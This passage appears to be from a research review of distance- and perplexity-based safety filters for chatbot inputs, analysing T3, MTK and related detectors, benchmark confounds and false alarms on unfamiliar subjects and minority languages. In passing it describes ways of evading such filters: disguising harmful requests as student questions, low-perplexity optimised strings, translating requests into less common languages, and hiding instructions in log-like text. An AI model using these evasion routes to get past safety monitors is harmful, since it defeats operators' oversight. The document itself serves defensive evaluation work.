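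T3 avoids the reversal, but it is weakest on BeaverTails and XSTest, where DuoGuard beat it by a wide margin. BeaverTails consists of questions to an assistant, much like those in the reference set. XSTest was designed around misleading vocabulary and includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. In both datasets, harmful prompts are hard to distinguish from safe ones by their form.

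The preferred and rejected answers in hh-rlhf were even harder to tell apart. Every method Ganguly and colleagues tried, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5, and the two kinds of answer had cosine similarities above 0.95. They attribute this result to the data rather than the method, because the preferred answers contained profanity, so the reference set already included the kind of text the filter was supposed to catch.

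That explanation is probably incomplete. Cleaning up the preferred answers would remove the profanity, but two answers to the same question would still share most of their content. The preference labels are also a weak measure of harm, since people may reject an answer for being dull or unhelpful. The result is therefore poor evidence about harm in particular, but it suggests that T3 cannot detect small differences in content, such as the difference between a correct dose and a dangerous one.

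### Harmful requests phrased as study questions

Distance can sometimes detect harmful text that looks innocent. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 requests from a published attack that rewrites harmful instructions as questions from a curious student. The reference set contained 1,250 prompts from Dolly, and another 250 served as the safe examples in the test. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98. They suggest that the rewritten requests still express harmful intent in unusual ways and that T3 succeeds when its reference set is properly clean.

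The result shows that sounding educational to a person isn't enough to get past T3, but T3 may not have detected the harm itself. All 46 requests came from one rewriting method, so they probably resembled one another, and T3 partly measures how close the texts under test are to each other. A student's tone may also be rare in Dolly. Without harmless questions in the same style, the test can't show whether T3 detects disguised harm or only the style of the disguise, in which case it would flag real students' questions too.

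The false positive rate reported for this test doesn't match its definition. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as a share of the safe prompts and report 4.35%. That figure equals 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, but no whole number out of the 250 safe prompts gives it. The same mismatch appears on OR-Bench, which combines harmless prompts that models tend to refuse with some toxic ones. The rate there for T3 with the Gaussian mixture is 22.17%, which equals 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number out of the 1,500 safe prompts.

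The figures therefore probably follow the convention in image research and give the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, the FPR@95 figures for AdvBench and the toxicity collections also measure how much harmful text T3 misses, rather than how much safe text it flags. On this reading, T3 would have caught only 12% to 22% of harmful prompts on BeaverTails at a false positive rate of 5%. AUROC is the same under either reading, so it is the safer figure to compare.

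### Harm or genre

T3's toxicity tests don't establish whether it detected harm or just a different type of text, and its scores on other collections strengthen that doubt. Four of the six toxicity collections consist of social media posts, and a fifth consists of readers' comments on news sites. T3's AUROC with the one-class SVM was about 0.99 on three collections of tweets, but 0.61 on BeaverTails and 0.58 on XSTest, whose prompts look more like the reference set.

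This pattern suggests that genre accounts for some of T3's success, although Ganguly and colleagues didn't test that directly. AdvBench may be an exception, because its requests are plainly worded and T3 still scored 0.97 on them. But T3 may have scored that high only because the requests resemble one another.

Earlier research on text gives some reason to expect a typicality filter to detect a change of genre, such as a tweet in a collection of chatbot instructions, more easily than a change of meaning, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise normal answer. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background shift, a change in things like style or genre, from semantic shift, a change in what the text is about or which category it belongs to. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, methods that estimate how probable a text is did better than methods based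 on a classifier's confidence when the background changed, and worse when the meaning changed. Typicality filters are closer to the methods that estimate probability.

Kadadekar measured how much the make-up of a test can inflate its results. The task was to judge whether an answer was safe, but the score used only the embedding of the prompt. It still reached an AUROC of 0.679 to 0.731 on the full BeaverTails collection and 0.741 to 0.831 on the full PKU-SafeRLHF collection, because some prompts lead to unsafe answers much more often than others.

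Once safe and unsafe answers shared the same prompts, the score fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without this control, a detector that learned nothing about answers could reach an AUROC of 0.8. Ensuring that no prompt appears in both the training and test data does not solve the problem, because new prompts on the same subjects contain the same clues.

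Trained classifiers can take the same shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on language models' internal activations, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Six of the collections were entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, so for those eleven, recognising the collection was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

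One of Fomin's classifiers had an AUROC of 0.996 on random splits of the data. When Fomin held out each collection in turn for testing and trained the classifier on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The gap remained in collections that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so collections with only one label were not the only cause. An AUROC of 0.912 is still far above guessing, so the classifier had also learned something that carried over to unfamiliar collections.

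Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the role of form more directly. They trained small classifiers on a model's activations to separate Alpaca or Dolly prompts from collections of harmful requests, including AdvBench and HarmBench. T3's reference set also comes partly from Alpaca and Dolly, and its tests also include AdvBench and HarmBench.

The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on familiar collections. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keep the grammar and length. One request about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless AdvBench and HarmBench requests to drop the original phrasing, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.

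A simple method that only counted words and short phrases had accuracies from 0.84 to 1.00 on the original task, mostly above 0.95, so the collections are easy to tell apart without understanding the requests. The rewording experiment is slightly less conclusive than it looks, because a language model also wrote Alpaca's instructions, and GPT-4o's rewordings may have resembled them in style. If so, a classifier could still have succeeded by recognising form.

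These experiments show that the standard collections contain enough clues about form for a classifier to score very highly without recognizing harm. They tested only trained classifiers, so they don't prove that T3 relies on the same clues. A typicality filter may be even more likely to do so, because it has no labels showing which differences from the reference set matter.

*PARALLAX* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting false statements by language models. It compares benchmarks that supply an answer in the prompt with benchmarks in which the model writes its own. A baseline that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98 on the supplied answers, but about 0.50, which is chance level, on answers the models wrote themselves. This is discouraging for detecting wrong dosages, because the easy clues disappeared when models wrote their own answers, as a chatbot would.

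The best evidence that T3 detects more than genre comes from OR-Bench, where the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. After Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to some of the safe prompts, its AUROC was 0.911 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.934 with the one-class SVM. The best of the older distance methods they compared reached 0.790. Since all the prompts are requests to a chatbot, a filter that could only tell tweets from instructions would fail here. But Ganguly and colleagues did not pair the safe prompts with toxic ones on the same topic, so differences in subject or phrasing could still account for part of the score.

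### A matched test

A better test would pair every unsafe text with a safe one on the same topic, in the same genre and language, and of about the same length. For example, the weather-station owner's question could be paired with one from someone who pastes the same forty lines and asks how to fake the readings to prevent a flood warning.

| | Ordinary chat request | Request with a pasted sensor log |
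|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | How to store garden chemicals safely | Why the rainfall readings are ten times too high |
| **Harmful** | How to poison somebody with garden chemicals | How to fake the readings and stop a flood warning |

If distance tracks harm, the scores should rise from the top row to the bottom. If it tracks genre, they should rise from left to right, and the two sensor-log requests should score about the same. A researcher could measure both effects by filling each cell with several hundred texts and scoring them against a reference set with many chat requests but few logs.

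Wang and colleagues' substitutions are a good model for prompts, and the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs for answers. The researcher would also have to check that rewriting left no telltale style, for example by confirming that length, punctuation and simple word counts cannot separate the two groups. For T3, the researcher should score each text against a pool of ordinary traffic rather than alongside hundreds of similar harmful texts.

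The set should include harms that need no disguise, such as wrong doses and false reports of success, because their safe and unsafe versions already match almost word for word. An AUROC near 0.5 on the whole set would mean distance had been measuring topic or form. If the AUROC stayed near the 0.93 that T3 reached on OR-Bench, Ganguly and colleagues' position would be much stronger.

Live traffic isn't matched, so a matched test could understate a distance filter's accuracy in use. If most people who ask about a certain poison mean harm, the filter may reasonably use the topic as a clue. But how well the clue works depends on who uses the service. The same filter would be less accurate on a service for toxicologists, where nearly everyone who asks about the poison has a legitimate reason.

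## False alarms on unfamiliar but legitimate requests

A flag is weak evidence of harm when much harmless text also lies far from the reference set. Frequent false alarms lower the likelihood ratio and can offset good recall. Researchers encountered this problem with perplexity filters in 2023.

### Perplexity filters and ordinary prompts

Alon and Kamfonas proposed a perplexity filter in 2023 to catch strings written by an optimiser. *SafeAligner* (2024) describes this filter as approving or denying each request according to its perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested their own filter, which caught nearly every such string, on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. On average across five models, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of these prompts, and the windowed version, which checks ten tokens at a time, flagged 8.9%.

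The false alarm rate depended heavily on which model was used to measure perplexity. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the ordinary prompts with ChatGLM and 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues concluded that perplexity filtering alone was "heavy-handed" and that dropping one harmless request in ten would be untenable.

Their choice of threshold partly explains the false alarms. They set it at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's harmful requests, so harmless requests could still exceed it. The filter flagged about 6% of the ordinary instructions and none of the plain AdvBench requests. If those were the only two kinds of request, a flag would be evidence that a request was harmless. *SafeAligner* also used the highest perplexity among harmful queries as the threshold for its baseline perplexity filter.

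Windowing gave extra protection. When the optimiser was also set to keep perplexity low, almost all of its strings passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

Jain and colleagues suggested reducing the harm from false alarms by passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them. One option was to have ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt, which tends to break an optimised string but keeps an ordinary request usable. In their tests, the paraphrase was limited to 100 tokens, which would suit a short question but is too short for the weather-station owner's forty lines of sensor readings.

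*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also reports using harmless emails to set a threshold with a chosen false positive rate. At that threshold, the filter worked extremely well against strings no person could read but poorly against readable attacks. The chosen rate applied only to emails like those used to set the threshold.

### What a threshold guarantees

The guarantee behind such a threshold depends on the scores being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is true when the texts are drawn independently from the same source.

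Suppose an operator scores n harmless texts that the filter did not use as references, and then a new harmless text arrives from the same source. There are now n + 1 scores, and the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of the original n scores, then

P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

With 99 texts and the threshold at the highest score, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. Conformal outlier tests, a family of statistical tests built on this argument, express it as a p-value. If s(x) is the new text's score and s₁ to sₙ are the original ones,

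p(x) = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The filter flags x if p(x) is no larger than the chosen error rate α. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data, and it holds for any encoder and any distance, even one that is useless for detecting harm.

But it does need the new text to come from the same source as the operator's sample. If the sample contains no sensor logs, the weather log's score is not equally likely to fall at every rank. The filter might flag nearly all such logs or none of them, and the operator cannot tell which from the sample.

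Even for text from the same source, the false positive rate is an average, and it can be much higher for some subjects. In an example from LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues, who measure distance to clusters of safe text, set one threshold that flagged 5% of safe texts overall. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe texts, it flagged nothing in 71 and more than half of the safe texts in seven. A user whose requests fell in one of those seven clusters would face a false positive rate above 50%.

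### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how thresholds set on curated prompts perform on real traffic. They set thresholds at a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, one of the curated collections in T3's reference set. They then applied these thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, 500 each from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

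The tests ran five detectors on four chat models. MTK compares the model's internal activations on a prompt with those on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, then flags patterns that are unusual for harmless ones. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled prompts. Only windowed perplexity scores the text alone, without looking for signs of harm inside the model.

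The first two columns of figures show false positive rates on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold. The last two show average recall across twelve jailbreak families on Llama-2, first with the Dolly threshold and then with a threshold set on ToxicChat.

| Detector | False positives, Llama-2 | False positives, all four models | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
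| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6–27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4–19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 7.8–30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 2.6–9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2–17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Chance explains little of the high false alarm rates. Because the threshold was set with only 200 prompts, the rate on new prompts could reach about 9% even if they came from the same distribution. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 9%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded the intended 5%, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

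Sample size wasn't the cause either. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false positive rate was lower than with Dolly. Thresholds also transferred better, though not perfectly, between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them.

MTK and the linear probe had an additional problem because some of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore scored lower than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold. An operator who takes both the reference set and the calibration sample from one public collection could make the same mistake.

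Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but recall fell sharply. On Llama-2, the detector missed 43% of attacks instead of 3.5%. Each flag was stronger evidence of an attack, since the likelihood ratio rose from about 4 to about 11. Much of the earlier recall had depended on the Dolly threshold, which also flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

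A small change in a detector's threshold could determine whether it caught an entire family of attacks. One family, SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimised string. Changing MTK's threshold on Llama-2 raised its false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and the share of SAA prompts it caught from 11.4% to 100%. MTK's AUROC for SAA, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.942.

At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use the model's internals averaged more than 41.6% recall. Windowed perplexity had lower average recall, but it still caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. A perplexity filter can therefore be useful alongside other detectors, at least for attacks that contain strange strings.

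### A test on two new kinds of harmless text

Most of the detectors in *Beyond AUROC* use harmful examples. Chen and colleagues tested a typicality filter more directly. They fitted FreqMask-KM, the simpler of their two cluster-based methods, to safe text alone and set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe text. They then gave it harmless text from two sources absent from the reference set: 10,042 sentence-completion questions from HellaSwag and 43,835 requests for help from hh-rlhf.

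The table shows how much of this new harmless text the filter flagged, and how much unsafe text it caught at the same threshold, before and after a repair that uses some labelled examples.

| Model | New harmless text flagged, before | After repair | Unsafe text caught, before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
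| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Before the repair, the filter flagged a larger share of the new harmless text than of the unsafe text on five of the six models, so when a user asked about those subjects, a flag would have been evidence that the text was safe. Recall is also much lower than in the earlier results for the same method, perhaps because those results gave three categories of unsafe text equal weight, while this test pools all the unsafe examples.

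Four fifths of the new text came from hh-rlhf, which Ganguly and colleagues list among the sources of T3's reference set. Even if the filter flagged every HellaSwag example with Qwen2, it must also have flagged at least 90% of the hh-rlhf requests to reach the total. One operator's filter can therefore flag requests that another's would treat as typical.

The repair works because unsafe text and new harmless text tend to land in different clusters. On every model, between two and nine clusters held half of the unsafe texts, and one to three held half of the new harmless ones, with no overlap between the two groups of clusters. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the score s(x) separately in each cluster c:

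g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c

Suppose a filter flags texts that score above 70, harmless sentence completions in one cluster score 80, and harmful requests in another score 60. Adding the same amount to every score would still leave the sentence completions with the higher score. Subtracting 30 in the first cluster and adding 20 in the second gives 50 and 80, so the filter flags only the harmful requests. The multiplier a_c can also be negative, which reverses the score in clusters where unsafe texts lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

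Chen and colleagues chose these numbers using the 1% samples of unsafe and new harmless text mentioned earlier, along with half of the familiar safe texts. This reduced false positives on the new harmless text to 4.1% or less on every model. Even about ten labelled examples of each new kind raised AUROC from 0.27–0.75 to 0.73–0.89.

This is a large improvement for little labelling, but the method loses its main advantage, which was that it needed no examples of harm. The repaired score depends partly on which clusters the labelled unsafe examples fell in, so the repair might help much less in detecting a new kind of attack that falls in a cluster with few such examples.

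The harmless examples used for the repair also came from the same two sources as the harmless text in the test. The result therefore shows that an operator can correct the filter for a new subject after collecting examples of it, but not that the filter would make fewer mistakes on a third subject, such as weather logs, for which nobody had labelled examples.

### What T3's over-refusal result measures

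OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, so it seems a natural test of how often T3 flags unusual but harmless requests. Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 22.2% for T3 with the Gaussian mixture, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard 3, 43.5% for DuoGuard and 53.2% for PolyGuard.

For this test, however, T3's reference set was 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, and the 1,500 harmless test prompts came from the same pool, so the two sets were exchangeable. The reference set therefore contained thousands of examples of exactly the kind of request that was supposed to be difficult. The result shows how well T3 can separate harmless from toxic prompts when its reference set covers the subject, but it is little evidence of how well T3 handles unfamiliar requests.

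Like T3's other FPR@95 figures, the percentages seem to give the share of harmful prompts that a filter misses, not its false alarm rate. Llama Guard 3's 14.8% fits this reading, since it equals 89 of the 600 toxic prompts. If this reading is right, both filters flagged about 5% of harmless prompts by design.

Llama Guard 3 did better than T3 at this setting on either reading, though T3 had the higher AUROC (0.911 with the Gaussian mixture, against 0.891). Ganguly and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard 3 may have overfitted to OR-Bench, since its results elsewhere were weaker, but they had fitted T3 itself to OR-Bench's own prompts.

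Adding a language model's written safety analysis to each prompt before embedding it raised T3's reported rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. The proposed explanation is that the explicit safety labels moved borderline but harmless prompts closer to harmful ones. A fairer test of false alarms would keep the general reference set, fix the threshold on it, and count how many of OR-Bench's harmless prompts T3 flagged.

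### Guard models make mistakes too

Defenders of typicality filters can reply that every safety system depends on the data its developers used. Ganguly and colleagues argue that supervised classifiers fail when the subject changes, and that models trained on human preferences refuse too many requests that differ from the examples people rated. They regard the need for a well-chosen reference set as a limitation T3 shares with these other methods.

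The linear probe was trained on labelled examples, yet it flagged 12% to 20% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts at a threshold meant to flag 5%, which is only somewhat better than MTK. In the test with HellaSwag and hh-rlhf, the probe flagged 1.7% to 7.0% of the new harmless text, far less than the unrepaired distance score did. The repaired LearnedMask-LoRA, the other method from Chen and colleagues, flagged only 0.7% or less.

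A guard model may give a harmless programming question a high score because it contains a word associated with harm, such as "kill", but an unfamiliar subject doesn't necessarily raise the score. A typicality filter, by contrast, is designed to give unfamiliar text a high score, so its false alarms are most likely on new subjects.

Operators can also add harmless but unfamiliar text to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili examples. This can be better than raising the threshold, which lets more text through on every subject. With nearest-neighbour distance, adding sensor logs, for example, mainly lowers the scores of texts that resemble sensor logs. An attacker could exploit that by hiding instructions in something that looks like a log, but the filter would treat other text much as before.

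With MTK, by contrast, changing the reference prompts to cover one attack also affected detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks and reset the threshold each time. On Llama-3, the share of SAA prompts caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average recall on the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

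These changes show that an operator should repeat the whole test after changing the references, including for attacks that seem unrelated to the change. The changes were to harmful examples, so they don't show what adding harmless logs would do.

### Who meets the filter first

Adding examples to the reference set helps later users, but not the first people to send a new kind of request. These are most likely to be people whose work is new, such as a researcher pasting output from an instrument nobody else has, or a novelist inventing a dialect for a character. Their requests may be far from the reference set because nobody has made similar ones before.

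A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless messages are about subjects missing from the reference set, and the filter flags 60% of those messages but only 1% of the others. The overall false positive rate is about 2.2%, but the 2% of messages on unfamiliar subjects account for about 55% of the false alarms.

Each person also sends many messages through the filter. If messages were flagged independently, someone asking about a familiar subject would have a 90% chance of sending ten without a flag. The novelist, whose messages are flagged 60% of the time, would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000. In practice, one person's messages resemble one another, so some users might have no trouble while others find nearly everything blocked.

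How long the false alarms last depends partly on the filter. If it uses nearest-neighbour distance with k = 50, adding the first few examples of a new subject to the reference set may barely change the score. A smaller k would let the filter adapt sooner, but a few bad examples in the set could then more easily make similar harmful text look typical.

Automatic blocking can keep a subject unfamiliar to the filter. If the operator updates the reference set only with messages that passed the filter, it will block the next request of the same kind too. Users who give up also stop sending the examples that would have corrected the mistake.

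Human review can break this cycle, but it may be slowest for new subjects. Unlike the weather log, a page of unfamiliar chemical notation might need a chemist to review it. Until a chemist had read it, the operator wouldn't know whether to add it to the reference set or block similar messages.

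## False alarms on minority languages and dialects

A request can be far from the reference set because of its language alone. Feng and colleagues tested this with 500 harmless conversations like the familiar ones in MOOD, their benchmark of unforeseen failures. They machine-translated the conversations into Swahili, so only the language was new. They kept each monitor's threshold at the level that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

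| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Harmless Swahili flagged | Average recall on unsafe text |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| Guard with a model's stated uncertainty | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% | 44.8% |

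With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili text, more than twice the share of unsafe text it flagged. A flag on a Swahili conversation is therefore almost no evidence of harm. Even if the monitor flagged every harmful Swahili conversation, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.984, so a flag would raise the odds of harm by less than 2%.

The guard model's 0% false alarm rate on Swahili could mean that it labels everything in Swahili safe, and MOOD has no set of harmful Swahili conversations to check this. The guard had already learned to treat tool calls as safe, and it may have done the same with Swahili. People have bypassed chatbots' safeguards by translating harmful requests into less common languages, so an operator has some reason to worry about languages that its guard model never learned.

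The stated-uncertainty method avoided most of the false alarms. Feng and colleagues prompted a general instruction-following model to estimate how certain it was about whether a conversation was acceptable, then combined that estimate with the guard's score. This improved recall 40% as much as Mahalanobis distance did, with hardly any false alarms on Swahili. With the smallest Qwen guard, however, average recall fell from 29.3% to 28.3%.

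### What 20 examples can repair

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing average recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the flagged text is harmless.

The mathematics of Mahalanobis distance helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. Suppose a reference set contains m texts in a new language and n others. The Mahalanobis distance from the set's centroid to the average of the new group can't exceed

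D ≤ √(n / m)

The limit exists because a distant group also increases the variance in its own direction, and the score divides by that variance. With 20 Swahili texts and 40,000 others, the limit is √2,000, or about 45, no matter how differently the encoder represents Swahili. Distances in MOOD typically ran from 50 to 100, so a shift of that size would no longer be much larger than ordinary variation. With 200 Swahili texts, the limit would be about 14. Some texts can still exceed the threshold because individual texts also differ from their group's average.

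The same 20 examples would do little to reduce false alarms from a nearest-neighbour filter with k set to 50, because a new Swahili message's fiftieth-nearest neighbour would still be in English.

A false positive rate of 7.6% is also well above the 1% target. If flags were independent, a Swahili speaker who sent ten harmless messages would have a 55% chance of at least one flag, compared with 10% for a user whose messages met the target. The examples added in the repair would also make harmful Swahili look more typical, which could make it harder to detect. MOOD doesn't measure that effect, so the unchanged recall doesn't rule it out.

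Machine translation may have made the repair look better than it would be in use. One of the translated conversations is a knock-knock joke that depends on "orange" sounding like "aren't", and the pun is lost in Swahili. Swahili speakers would tell different jokes, and many mix English or slang into their messages. The 20 added examples were probably machine translated too, which would make them more like the test conversations than like what Swahili speakers write.

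Feng and colleagues knew which language was missing because they had introduced it themselves. An operator would have to discover the gap, then find someone who reads the language to confirm that the flagged messages are harmless. This is easy for Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers and good translation software, but would be harder for a language with neither.

### Why language affects distance

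Encoders can group texts by language as well as by meaning. If nearly all of a reference set is in English, its embeddings hardly vary along the direction that separates English from Swahili. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1 and a Swahili text lies 8 units from the mean, Mahalanobis distance divides 8 by 0.1, so this direction alone contributes a distance of 80. This rescaling helps detect subtle oddities in harmful answers, but it also magnifies harmless differences in language.

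A model trained on little text in a language predicts that language badly, which can raise perplexity. Perplexity also depends on how the model splits words into tokens. Swahili often expresses a whole clause in one word, such as *ninakupenda* ("I love you"), which combines parts meaning "I", the present tense, "you" and "love". A tokeniser built mainly from English text may break such a word into many pieces.

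However, splitting a word into more pieces doesn't always raise perplexity. Suppose a model gives the first of four pieces a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the others 1 in 2, because the beginning of the word makes the rest easier to guess. The perplexity over the four pieces is 8,000^(1/4), or about 9.5, even though the model gave the whole word a probability of only 1 in 8,000. This averaging may partly explain why perplexity flagged far fewer Swahili conversations than Mahalanobis distance did.

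A windowed perplexity filter is more likely to flag a message that takes more tokens, because each additional window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a message with 10 windows would have about a 1% chance of being flagged. The same message in a language that needed three times as many tokens would have about a 3% chance, even if none of its windows had higher perplexity.

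Dialects are harder to study because they share most of their words with the standard language. Somebody writing in Scots might use "dinnae" for "don't" and "ken" for "know" in an otherwise ordinary English sentence. If the dialect makes a quarter of the tokens ten times less likely, perplexity rises by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. A sentence with a perplexity of 40 in standard English would then have one of about 71. The dialect changes the filter's decision only if the threshold lies between those values, so some dialect speakers would run into this problem often and others rarely. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Ganguly and colleagues tested harmless text in a dialect of English.

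Users also have fewer ways to avoid these false alarms. The weather-station owner could leave out the log and describe the fault in a sentence. Someone who writes only Swahili has no similar option, and a dialect speaker would have to stop writing in their dialect.

### When low perplexity was the trigger

Perplexity has also disadvantaged some writers because their text was too predictable. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers practising for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed about 61% of these essays to AI, but they classified most essays by American eighth-graders correctly. Many such detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which are easy to predict.

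The bias is avoidable. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native speakers. Their result suggests that the groups represented in a detector's development data can matter more than whether it uses perplexity.

A safety filter that flags high perplexity would probably accept the plain sentences that those detectors misclassified, but it might still flag a learner's spelling mistakes. A two-sided typicality test could flag both.

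### T3's multilingual results

Ganguly and colleagues report much more encouraging results for their typicality filter, T3. They tested it on harmful prompts in 15 languages from two collections, RTP-LX and XSafety. On RTP-LX, T3 with the one-class SVM had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of that collection's 14 languages. The guard model DuoGuard did better in five of them, including English and Chinese, but its AUROC ranged from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French.

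The T3 paper concludes that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in every language, so operators no longer need to collect multilingual data or calibrate the filter for each language. That conclusion requires harmless text in each language to pass the filter, but only the harmful prompts changed between languages, as in T3's test on specialised subjects. The safe prompts always came from T3's safe collection, here 30,000 prompts from the second release of OpenAssistant.

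Ganguly and colleagues describe T3 as trained only on English. If they kept only the English prompts, a filter that flagged every non-English message would have scored perfectly in 13 of the 14 RTP-LX languages. However, their description of the data mentions no language filter, and much of OpenAssistant's collection is not in English.

According to its dataset card, the main release of OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* has 135,174 messages, 48% of them in English. Some of the languages in T3's test are well represented, and others are almost absent.

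| Language | Messages in the main release | T3's AUROC on RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| English | 64,513 | 0.980 |
| Spanish | 28,199 | 0.980 |
| Russian | 13,935 | 0.977 |
| Turkish | 37 | 0.982 |
| Korean | 24 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 0 | 0.979 |

Only 14 of the 208,584 messages in the full release are in Hindi, so T3 had practically no harmless Hindi to learn from or be tested on, whether or not Ganguly and colleagues filtered by language. The result shows that T3 flags harmful Hindi, but not that it passes harmless Hindi.

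Language can't be the whole explanation, because T3 did equally well when the safe and harmful prompts were all in English. But that result could depend on genre, or on scoring up to 800 harmful prompts from one collection together, as in T3's other tests.

The experiment that added a language model's safety analysis to each prompt suggests that language did affect the scores. With the Gaussian mixture, T3's AUROC on RTP-LX rose from 0.952 to 0.982 in Spanish but fell from 0.955 to 0.907 in English. Ganguly and colleagues found that the model often wrote its labels in the prompt's language, which made the embeddings less consistent. Spanish labels may therefore have pushed harmful Spanish prompts further from safe ones. Adding the analysis lowered results on XSafety, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

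T3 might still handle harmless Hindi better than MOOD's monitor handled Swahili, because one of its encoders, BGE-M3, is designed for many languages, although another, E5-Large-v2, is designed for English. Researchers could find out by following MOOD's procedure, which would mean keeping the existing threshold, translating several hundred safe prompts into Hindi, and counting how many T3 flags. Prompts written by Hindi speakers would be even better than translated ones.

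### How a small group disappears in an average

A low overall false positive rate can hide frequent false alarms on one language, just as it can on an unfamiliar subject. Suppose a service receives a million harmless messages, 5,000 of them in Swahili, and its filter flags the Swahili messages at the rate measured in MOOD before the repair. Those false alarms would add at most 0.5 percentage points to the overall false positive rate.

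| | Harmless messages | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 5,000 | 4,920 | 98.4% |
| All other languages | 995,000 | 5,080 | 0.51% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.00% |

The Swahili messages add only 0.49 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate, so the operator can still meet a 1% target by flagging about 0.51% of everything else. Swahili speakers then receive almost half of the false alarms, although they send only one message in 200. A filter can flag every harmless message from any group that sends less than 1% of the harmless traffic and still meet a 1% target, provided it flags few enough of the other messages.

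Setting the threshold on live traffic would not fix this, because the threshold in the example is already right on average. It can only correct a threshold that was set on curated prompts. A small calibration sample may also contain no messages from the group. If 0.5% of harmless messages are in Swahili, a random sample of 200 harmless messages has about a 37% chance of including none in Swahili.

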